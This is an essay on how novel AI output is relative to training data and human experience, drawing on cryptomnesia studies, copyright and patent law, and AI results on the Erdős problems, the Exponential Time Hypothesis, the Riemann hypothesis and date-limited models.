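Children hear about 13,000 words a day, or roughly 19 million in their first four years, according to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 12 at 24 to 84 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for the average college-age person. By contrast, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion training tokens in 119 languages for the Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models.

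| Learner | Words or tokens | Relative to the college student |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by age 4 | 19 million | 0.05 |
| Child, by age 12 | 24–84 million | 0.07–0.24 |
| College student | 350 million | 1 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 17,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | over 32 trillion | over 91,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 103,000 |

The human estimates don't fit together well. A student would have to take in 33 million words a year to get from 84 million at age 12 to 350 million at age 20, which is almost five times the highest rate for children. Reading may explain part of the jump. The model figures probably overstate the amount of separate human writing, because tokens are shorter than words and Qwen3's developers generated trillions of the tokens with older models. Even if these errors add up to a factor of ten, Qwen3 trained on about ten thousand times as much text as a student has encountered.

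Text is only part of what people learn from. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing token counts may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting while a language model gets only the text. Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's eyes take in about 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. At four bytes per token, the Qwen3 corpus is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about a seventh of that, although most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier.

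Counting words also assumes that each one teaches a child as much as it teaches a model. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested this with parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ

where *t* is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, doubling the age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. He then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and calculated the corresponding figure for the growth of their knowledge with more text. It stayed around 1.

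A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. A few encounters can therefore make something familiar to a person but leave it almost new to a model. Frank's evidence comes from a statistical fit, not an experiment on children. He notes that larger models can also learn from examples in a prompt, which his analysis of training doesn't cover.

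### Old to the model, new to us, and the reverse

If a learner takes in *N* words and a subject comes up at a rate of *f* per word, the expected number of encounters is *N* × *f*. Suppose that texts mention an old whaling custom for deciding which ship owns a harpooned whale once in a billion words. A student who has encountered 350 million words would have seen 0.35 mentions on average. If mentions are scattered at random, the chance of having seen none is e^(−0.35), or about 70 percent. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have seen about 36,000 on average. A puzzle about the custom would seem new to most people who set it, and a clever answer might impress them, but the answer would be new only to the beholder, in Franceschelli and Musolesi's terms, because the model's training data covered the custom so many times.

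Everyday experiences can be new to a language model if people seldom write them down. In "Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In the web text they examined, "murdered" was more than ten times as common as "exhaled", although everybody exhales all day. Similarly, every adult knows how a wet sock catches on a damp heel and how to pull it free, but few authors have described it. Answering a question about the sock correctly might take a language model further from its training data than writing a sonnet about tax law.

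There is some indirect evidence that everyday talk leaves out much of the speakers' surroundings. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos of individual children's lives. With more data, these models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. A parent who says "not in there!" to a child putting toast in a video recorder doesn't need to name either object, because the child can see both. Training on images and video should give a model some of this missing knowledge, though not how things feel to the touch.

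A human judge's sense of what is unusual is a poor guide to what is new for a model, because the training data may include things the judge finds unusual and lack things the judge finds ordinary. It is still the right guide if the only question is whether readers will find a story fresh.

### Scoring people against books they never read

The measurements of wording have a related problem. Lu and colleagues scored human and machine writing against the same web documents, which stand in for the models' training data, but no novelist has read 900 million web pages. A match in a model's passage may be a phrase the model learned from the web, while a match in a novel may only show that other people have used the same phrase. The scores are therefore evidence about what is new to the model, but for novelists they are closer to a measure of what is new in history.

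It isn't obvious whether measuring novelty against the web favors the novelist or the models. Removing documents from a reference set can raise a text's novelty score but never lower it. If everything the novelist had read were on the web, then comparing her writing with only her own reading could widen her lead over the models but not narrow it. But she has also read printed books and letters and listened to her relatives, and any phrase she took from them counts as new if it isn't on the web. The same is true of phrases a closed model takes from its private data.

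The score also ignores dates. A match with a web page from 2019 lowers the score of a novel from 1926, even though the page can't be the novel's source. Lu and colleagues removed copies and quotations, but that wouldn't remove a phrase a blogger had picked up from the novelist without knowing where it came from. But a model's text always comes later than its corpus, so every match in the corpus is a possible source.

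A fair comparison between a model and a person would use the same kind of reference set for both. Researchers could test whether a text is new in history by comparing it with everything published before it. To test whether it is new to its maker, they would need to compare a model's text with its training data and a person's text with everything that person had experienced.

Outside a short experiment, nobody can check whether something is new relative to everything a person has experienced. For most models, the obstacle is that developers disclose too little about the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. None adequately documented the overlap between training data and tests, and only three adequately documented which domains the text came from. All 14 open-source releases provided enough to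 reproduce the data, but none of the 27 that published only their weights did. Islam and Zaman stress that failing a criterion means only that the documentation was insufficient. The developers may have checked the overlap without publishing the result.

Researchers can also train a model on about as many words as a person encounters. The main track of the BabyLM competition allows less than 100 million words, about what a child encounters by early adolescence. If such a model still copied more than a child does, the amount of training text could not explain the difference. But models trained on so little text are much weaker than the web-scale models people argue about.

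### Borrowing without knowing it

Memory experiments allow the comparison on a small scale because the researchers know what the participants have just heard. Cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, is mistaking a remembered idea for a new one. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied it in "Cryptomnesia: Delineating Inadvertent Plagiarism" (1989). People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Afterward, each person tried to recall their own answers and then to think of others that nobody in the group had given.

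Participants were told not to repeat other people's answers, but they did so in about 3 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the task. They most often repeated the person who had spoken just before them, perhaps because they had been busy preparing their own answers.

Later experiments used tasks closer to invention. Martin Bink, Richard Marsh and colleagues (1999) had students read proposals for reducing traffic accidents, some attributed to traffic planners and some to other students. When the participants then wrote their own proposals, they reused more of the ideas attributed to planners. Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead (2005) asked people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and later to improve some of the group's ideas. A week afterward, participants were much more likely to remember another person's idea as their own if they had worked on improving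 it.

People in these experiments may repeat an answer without copying it. Someone who has forgotten that a neighbor said "oboe" may think of oboes independently, just as a model may independently arrive at a phrase that happens to be in its corpus. The 3 to 9 percent can't be compared with the share of a chatbot's answer that matches the web, because the first is based on single words from a narrow category and the second on strings of 50 characters. The experiments do show that a person can sincerely but wrongly believe an idea is new within minutes of hearing it.

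### Copyright and patents

American law has a separate test for each of Boden's two kinds of novelty. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work is original, and so eligible for copyright, if its author created it independently and it shows at least a little creativity. The Court imagined two poets who, unaware of each other, compose the same poem. Neither poem is novel, but both are original, and Boden's twelve-year-old would pass the same test.

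A copied work is not independent, even if the copier is unaware of copying. In 1976 a federal court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Courts cannot inspect a composer's memory, so they usually infer copying from the defendant's access to the earlier work and the similarity between the two works. Access was easy to show in Harrison's case because the Chiffons' song had been a number-one hit.

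Patent law judges whether an invention is new by comparing it with the prior art, which is roughly everything already public, rather than with what the inventor knew. The invention must also not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Someone who independently reinvents a known device gets no patent, however obscure the earlier source. In 1986, an appeals court held in *In re Hall* that a single doctoral thesis in a German university library counted as prior art because the library had catalogued it.

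The requirement that an invention not be obvious also partly resolves the dispute over recombination. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if the results are predictable. A combination of old parts can still earn a patent if its result is unpredictable. To apply this test, courts imagine a skilled worker who knows all the relevant prior art, which no person does. A large language model slightly resembles this imagined worker.

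US law currently requires a human author and a human inventor, so the copyright and patent tests can serve only as analogies for a model's own output. Under the copyright test, output that resembles something on the web is hard to defend as independent work, because the model almost certainly had access to the source. Under the patent test, the model's training data doesn't matter, because every invention is compared with the same public record. A company that advertises a proof as the model's own idea therefore needs evidence that the model didn't copy it, but to advertise it as the first proof of the theorem, the company needs to search the literature.

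### Do models face a double standard?

In "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?" (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often judge machines by a human-centered standard while exaggerating how well people meet it. He calls this anthropofabulation, a term he had coined for research on animals. A critic who dismisses a model for recombining what it has read may be comparing it with an imagined author who borrows nothing. Shakespeare took most of his plots from earlier works, and Brown and Murphy's participants unintentionally listed musical instruments that their neighbors had already named. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some human writing is "mediocre, tedious and unoriginal" and that they deliberately chose professionals for comparison.

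The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in "Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons" (2020), adds that a difference in performance may come from the test conditions rather than from ability. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, people seem unable to recognize the object that an image classifier identifies in a picture of meaningless patterns. But when they have to choose from a set of labels, as the classifier does, they often pick the label it picked. Similarly, a comparison of stories by people and models could have people write a single unrevised draft from the model's prompt, or let the model revise as often as a novelist does.

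A critic can still ask for more evidence from a model than from a person, because the model has read more. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of having seen a puzzle's published solution, and a model has a 90 percent chance. Either will reproduce the solution if they have seen it, and otherwise has a 10 percent chance of working it out. The person's probability of giving the solution is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11, and only 9 percent of such successes come from memory. The model's probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91, and 99 percent of its successes come from memory. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the person can work out the solution, but almost no evidence that the model can, even though they are equally able to do so.

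The critic is therefore judging both makers by the same standard, the probability that each worked the answer out, even though their histories differ. The same standard applies among people. A Shakespeare scholar who compared sleep to knitting would get less credit than the twelve-year-old.

How much stricter the test should be depends on how much the model retains, and a model can't retain most of what it has read. If it can recall only one in ten of the solutions it has seen, and has the usual 10 percent chance of working out any it can't recall, memory accounts for about half of its successes instead of 99 percent. The size of the training corpus alone therefore doesn't justify dismissing a model's answer.

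The reply also concerns only what is new to the maker, so it gives no reason to hold a model to a stricter test of historical novelty. When a model solves an open problem, its training data may have contained every technique in the proof, but not the solution, because nobody had written it down.

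## New to the public record: results no one had published

When a model solves an open problem, one that specialists have tried and failed to solve, it can't have taken the whole solution from its training data. This holds even if the developer keeps the data secret, so solving open problems is the best available evidence that a closed model has produced something new, though that evidence is only as strong as the case that the problem was open.

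A rough calculation shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose that 5 percent of the "open" problems on a list have forgotten solutions somewhere in a model's training data, and that the model recalls such a solution half the time and otherwise has a 1 percent chance of working the problem out. It then recalls solutions to 2.5 percent of the problems and works out just under 1 percent, so about 72 percent of its successes come from memory, even though 95 percent of the list really was open. For a famous problem, the chance of a forgotten solution might be one in 10,000 instead of one in 20, and memory would then explain only about 0.5 percent of successes.

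### Results, methods and questions

Research can produce a new result, a new method or a new question, and any of these can come without the others. Each record-breaking Mersenne prime is a new result, but mathematicians confirm it with a test that Édouard Lucas devised in the 1870s and Derrick Lehmer refined in 1930. In 1949, Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg used new methods to prove the prime number theorem, which others had already proved in 1896. When Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, he asked a new question that he could not answer.

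A solution to an open problem is direct evidence only that the result is new. Every technique in the solution may come from published work, and someone else has usually posed the problem.

### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and lectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects them on a website that lists each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

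Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom explained that "open" on his website only meant that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, so the solutions were already in the public record, although they were new to Bloom and probably to most visitors to his website.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who contributes to the website, still saw value in the searches. He argued at the time that AI would help mathematics most in the near term by doing such routine work on a large scale, and less by attacking the hardest problems. Old solutions can be hard to find because their authors may have used different terms and never mentioned Erdős.

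Tao later started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known precedent from those that turned out to have one, and includes a warning that "open" is a provisional label because few people have worked on some of these problems. In January 2026 he reported that AI had solved problem 728, which concerns factorials, "more or less autonomously". Volunteers had searched the literature and found no earlier proof, only similar results with similar proofs, so as far as anyone could tell, AI had proved a new result using an existing method.

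Problem 281 was harder to classify. GPT-5.2 proved it in the same month, and Tao at first thought it might be the clearest case so far of AI solving an open problem. Then a reader of the website noticed that the statement follows from two theorems that had been in print for decades, although apparently nobody had combined them to get it. GPT-5.2 had proved it a different way.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that published work supports but no one has drawn. His example was two sets of papers, one on how fish oil affects the blood and one on Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Together they suggested fish oil as a treatment, but the two groups of researchers did not cite each other. A literature search can easily miss such a conclusion because no single document contains it.

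### Known tools in new solutions

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, wrote that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human had received credit for the solution itself and none should.

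On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that the model had failed on more than 90 percent of the problems it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42 percent in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By October 10, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

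The proof checker Lean can't show that a result is new. A proof copied from a 1961 paper would pass its checks just as an original one would, so someone still has to search the literature.

Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. A general proof needs an argument that covers every case. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the prompts for the rest contained a useful hint.

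In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that if mathematicians understood the "clever new ideas" in all these papers, they could use them to do many other things. If an idea solved further problems, that would be good evidence of a new method rather than a lucky route to one answer. But collecting that evidence takes time, and people have to understand the proofs first.

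### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a result about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ attempts.

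In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some positive constant *c*, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many researchers have since assumed ETH to argue that other problems are hard.

ETH is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm needs about

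2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where *C* is a constant. The number that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks extremely slowly. With *C* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 for 2¹⁰²⁴.

The algorithm has no practical use. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated from its parameters that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In his note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he also confirms that OpenAI's Lean code states the intended result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound. ETH was a claim about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so the refutation is a new result whether or not anyone can run the algorithm.

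Anthropic posted its own refutation a day after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI had not yet published anything on the subject on October 16, so the model could not have copied OpenAI's proof.

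Two companies' models refuted ETH independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton collected many cases of scientists independently making the same discovery, and argued that this becomes likely once the necessary ideas are in circulation. The two refutations similarly suggest that published mathematics was already fairly close to the result, but they do not establish it, because the companies may also have trained their models in similar ways.

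Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including research on tensor networks, counting problems and the octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. Few people would expect octonions in a paper about 3-SAT, so the combination may be new even if its parts are old. However, a list of references doesn't show how much each work contributed.

A method's novelty is easier to judge once someone has written the method up clearly. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside group that would study the result before its release, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes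 another from a month later. The central idea was evidently small enough for people to extract, so they can compare it with earlier work.

Fortnow accepts that AI can find new proofs but doubts that it can find every kind of method. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions they can quickly check. The refutation of ETH doesn't contradict his view, because it comes nowhere near settling that question.

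### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals 0 has real part 1/2, apart from some "trivial" zeros whose positions are well known. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

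Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted it. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years, so nobody seriously suspects that Claude found one that had already been published.

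Nobody can yet say how new the method is. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, and he expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine reports that his short outline of the argument makes no sense to experts. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

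Early comments suggest that the proof recombines known mathematics on an enormous scale. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that, on present evidence, Alpöge and Claude did not have to invent a new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can.

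Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, also measures how many fields a proof draws on and how often a step in one field uses a step from another. On the first measure, a proof whose steps are spread evenly over four fields scores 4. These figures describe a proof's breadth, not its novelty, since a good encyclopedia article might link just as many fields without containing any new ideas.

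Zador reports that Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. These standards are quite different, because a proof could meet the second with entirely familiar parts, much as a good analogy does in Boden's account of combinational creativity. Claude's proof may meet the second standard, but mathematicians will have to distill the argument to find out. The proof could also contain a new type of mathematics, since nobody has read all 60,000 pages.

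Experts have already worked through an earlier OpenAI result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it only requires the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. One expert called the proof's implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

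The proof of the full hypothesis is also weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the refutation of ETH is. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres. Quanta Magazine wrote that the Riemann proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Claude's share of the work grew over time. Without a full record of their exchanges, outsiders can't tell which ideas were his.

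Some critics deny that the Lean code is a proof. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, mathematicians don't yet have a proof. But this is a dispute about what to call the code, and it doesn't change the fact that nobody knew the Riemann hypothesis was true until November.

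Tao has argued, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should care less about who is first and more about digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". The right proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well come after the first and contribute a new method for an old result, as Erdős and Selberg did for the prime number theorem.

### Who asked the question?

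People posed all of these problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to try, and Riemann and the inventors of ETH stated their hypotheses long before anyone could ask a language model about them. The solutions are therefore not evidence that a model can find a question worth asking.

New questions are easy to produce, but it is hard to find one whose answer would matter. For example, probably nobody has ever asked for the sum of the digits of the ten-billionth prime multiplied by the number of sheep in Wales, and nobody needs the answer. A proof checker can't test whether an answer would matter.

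Computers were suggesting worthwhile questions before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines) and proposed inequalities that held for every graph in its collection. Several mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on its conjectures. The program could not prove them, so it could contribute a new question without a new result.

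### A repeat pattern in DNA

Language models have also searched for things that nobody had specifically asked about. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a molecular biology laboratory and its first discovery. Claude agents there read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. James O'Donnell reports in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese edition of his MIT Technology Review article, that after 21 hours, 950 agents had found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. The DNA sequence was not new, but Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before. The company called it "reminiscent" of the pattern that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

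Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told the *New York Times* that his team had already discovered this pattern. He regularly used Claude in his work and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denied it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of O'Donnell's article, adds that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

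Mestre's claim doesn't contradict Anthropic's if his team had not published the pattern. A finding can be new to the public record but already known in the field, because researchers often know things for months or years before they publish them. Whether the agents found the pattern independently is a separate issue. Assuming that nobody had published it, the main possibilities are these:

| What may have happened | New to the public record? | New to the field? | New to the agents? |
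|---|---|---|---|
| Mestre's team knew the pattern, and his chats played no part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mestre's team knew the pattern, and the agents drew on his chats | Yes | No | No |
| Mestre's team had found a different pattern | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Even a perfect literature search could not tell these cases apart, because the answer to the first question is the same in all of them. Someone would have to compare the two patterns and then check what data the agents could access. Anthropic could check the data, but outsiders have to rely on its word. Mestre's private notes would not usually count as prior art under patent law, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the agents worked the pattern out.

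This also slightly weakens the argument from open problems. People discuss unfinished work with chatbots, so a model could have had access to a solution that nobody has published. A leaked solution is very unlikely for ETH, since anyone with a complete refutation would surely have published it, but a leaked partial idea is harder to rule out. After OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a mathematician alleged that the company's models had used some of his work without credit.

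Other biologists objected that the finding was routine. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. His objection is separate from Mestre's, because how hard the pattern was to find is a different question from whether a human had already seen it.

The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Japanese researchers reported the original repeats in bacteria in 1987, without knowing what they were for. It took until 2007 for an experiment to show that they help bacteria resist viruses, and gene editing followed several years later. But this later work depended on someone first noticing the repeats. O'Donnell thinks narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot can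 do it.

The agents arguably contributed a new question more than a new result. They picked out a pattern and gave biologists a reason to ask what it does. The value of this contribution depends on experiments that people still have to run.

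## Tests built so that the answer cannot be in the training data

Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's agents had found their DNA pattern independently, because they could not inspect the agents' training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a question whose answer the model could not have read. They can train the model only on text written before a discovery, invent a world with its own laws, or write puzzles and keep them private.

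### Models that stop at a date

A date-limited model is trained only on text written before a chosen year. If a modern model derives special relativity, it may be repeating a textbook. A model limited to text from before 1905 was not trained on any such textbook, or on later paraphrases, translations and hints, and we can still check its answer against Einstein's. In Boden's terms, this tests psychological creativity, since the discovery is no longer new in history.

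*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of the three models compared here. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). A developer who publishes as mhla built GPT-1900.

| Model | Parameters | Training corpus | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of mainly English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions | 1930 |
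| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 98 percent of it from Harvard Library's books | 1913 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens of English | Before 1900 |

A cutoff is hard to enforce because old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and library records contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

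Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their corpus, but TypewriterLM still gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded. They identified a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* as the likely source. The library's record dated the whole series to 1882, the year it began, so the filter let later volumes through. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a late volume of the House of Representatives' journal, a series that began in 1789.

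### Measuring the leaks

Luo and colleagues tested all three models on events from 1700 to 2025. One of their measures, which Levine and colleagues had also used, is how surprising a model finds the description of an event:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

A 50-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ scores 1.2 bits per byte. For events after the cutoff, the average score rose from 1.14 to 1.61 for Talkie, from 1.24 to 1.60 for TypewriterLM and from 1.46 to 2.04 for GPT-1900. The rise suggests the cutoffs are mostly real, but a few leaked documents wouldn't show up in an average.

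They therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Under their strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed rule required only the detail. The table gives results for versions of the models trained to answer questions:

| Model | Events before the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict |
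|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These leakage rates are low partly because the models recall little of anything. If they recall leaked events as easily as older ones, about 1.7 percent of the later events appear in Talkie's training corpus, 3.0 percent in TypewriterLM's and 1.5 percent in GPT-1900's. The true shares could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than older ones, or lower, since the relaxed rule counts some lucky guesses as correct.

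Modern knowledge can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic in some ways, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern model. For TypewriterLM, they accepted only answers whose words came from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

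### Can a model from 1930 write Python?

Levine and colleagues used date-limited models to test programming, which is less exposed to leaks than history is. Python dates from 1991 and is unlikely to appear in scanned library books. The researchers trained pairs of models with the same design, one on text from before 1931 and the other on the web. They showed each model a few randomly chosen Python functions and asked it to write others, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

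The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

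Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That evidence is weak if Talkie needed many attempts, because the key line has only three plus or minus signs, and a program that flipped one at random would succeed a third of the time. The decoder is certainly new relative to the training corpus, but it is nearly a copy of the prompt. McCoy and colleagues include the prompt in the reference set because models can copy from it.

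### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to Levine and colleagues, he asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

A 1911 cutoff gives the model a considerable head start. Einstein had the central idea in 1907, that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model would have to complete a project whose main question was in print. However, most of this work was in German, so the English corpora used to train today's date-limited models would contain little of it.

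David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues set out a more formal Einstein Test in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. It has these steps:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge available before it, leaving out everything later. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test.
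3. The testing team explains the problems that scientists faced at the time, trying not to point toward the solution.
4. The system may ask for experimental results. Experts supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was not feasible then, the system may design its own, and the experts have it carried out.
5. The system announces a solution or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

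The committee chooses the discovery after developers have submitted their procedure, so they can't tune the system to one famous case, as they could in Hassabis's version, where they know the discovery in advance. The test also allows new experiments, which a fixed corpus doesn't. But someone has to assemble a clean corpus for each breakthrough, and the proposal doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass.

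### What GPT-1900 did

mhla has tried a smaller version of the test, described in the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The developer trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts and then presented it with observations that classical physics can't explain. They included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light does not make these electrons faster, which is hard to explain if light is simply a wave. In 1905 Einstein explained it by proposing that light comes in packets of energy.

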